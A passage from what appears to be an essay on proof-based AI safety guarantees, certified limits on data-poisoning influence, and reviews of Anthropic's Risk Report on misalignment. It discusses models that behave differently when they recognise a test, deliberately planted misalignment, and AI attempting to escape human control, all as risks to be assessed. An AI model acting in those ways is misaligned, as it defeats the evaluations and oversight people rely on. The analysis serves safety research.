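Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most prominent case for proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want an AI system to come with a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a proof, or at least a proven probability, that the system stays within them. Testing can't cover every situation a powerful system will encounter, and the system may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

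Critics mostly object to the first two ingredients. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world, so any guarantee is only as good as the model behind it, which will be a rough approximation at best. Nobody can write down all the ways an action might harm people, either. Better tools for finding proofs, including AI, don't solve these problems.

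This criticism mostly doesn't apply to limits on training influence, because they are much narrower claims. A dataset and a training algorithm are digital, so the theorem describes them exactly and needs no model of the world. Differential privacy doesn't need a definition of harm either. But the criticism still applies to the assumptions, since no theorem can establish that 100 accounts belong to 100 different people, or that clean training produces a trustworthy agent. The proof is useful when those assumptions are easier to check than the original question, which seems true for a screening classifier but doubtful for a whole assistant.

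Current safety arguments contain very few provable limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports the latter with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the training process and an assessment of the finished models. The last claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, takes up less than a page, and a poisoning certificate would belong in that section.

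In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and redacted nothing.

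A limit on training influence doesn't get weaker with each new model, as an argument from limited capabilities does, because the theorem assumes nothing about the model's capabilities. However, most of Anthropic's eight claims concern misalignment that nobody planted, and even a perfect poisoning certificate would not address that part of METR's criticism.

Cotra (2026) describes a more basic problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra also notes that companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could show to be false. The invoice company's claim is narrow, but an outsider could refute it by finding a retrained shard that votes differently, an inserted example that changes two files, or a 101st fake account.
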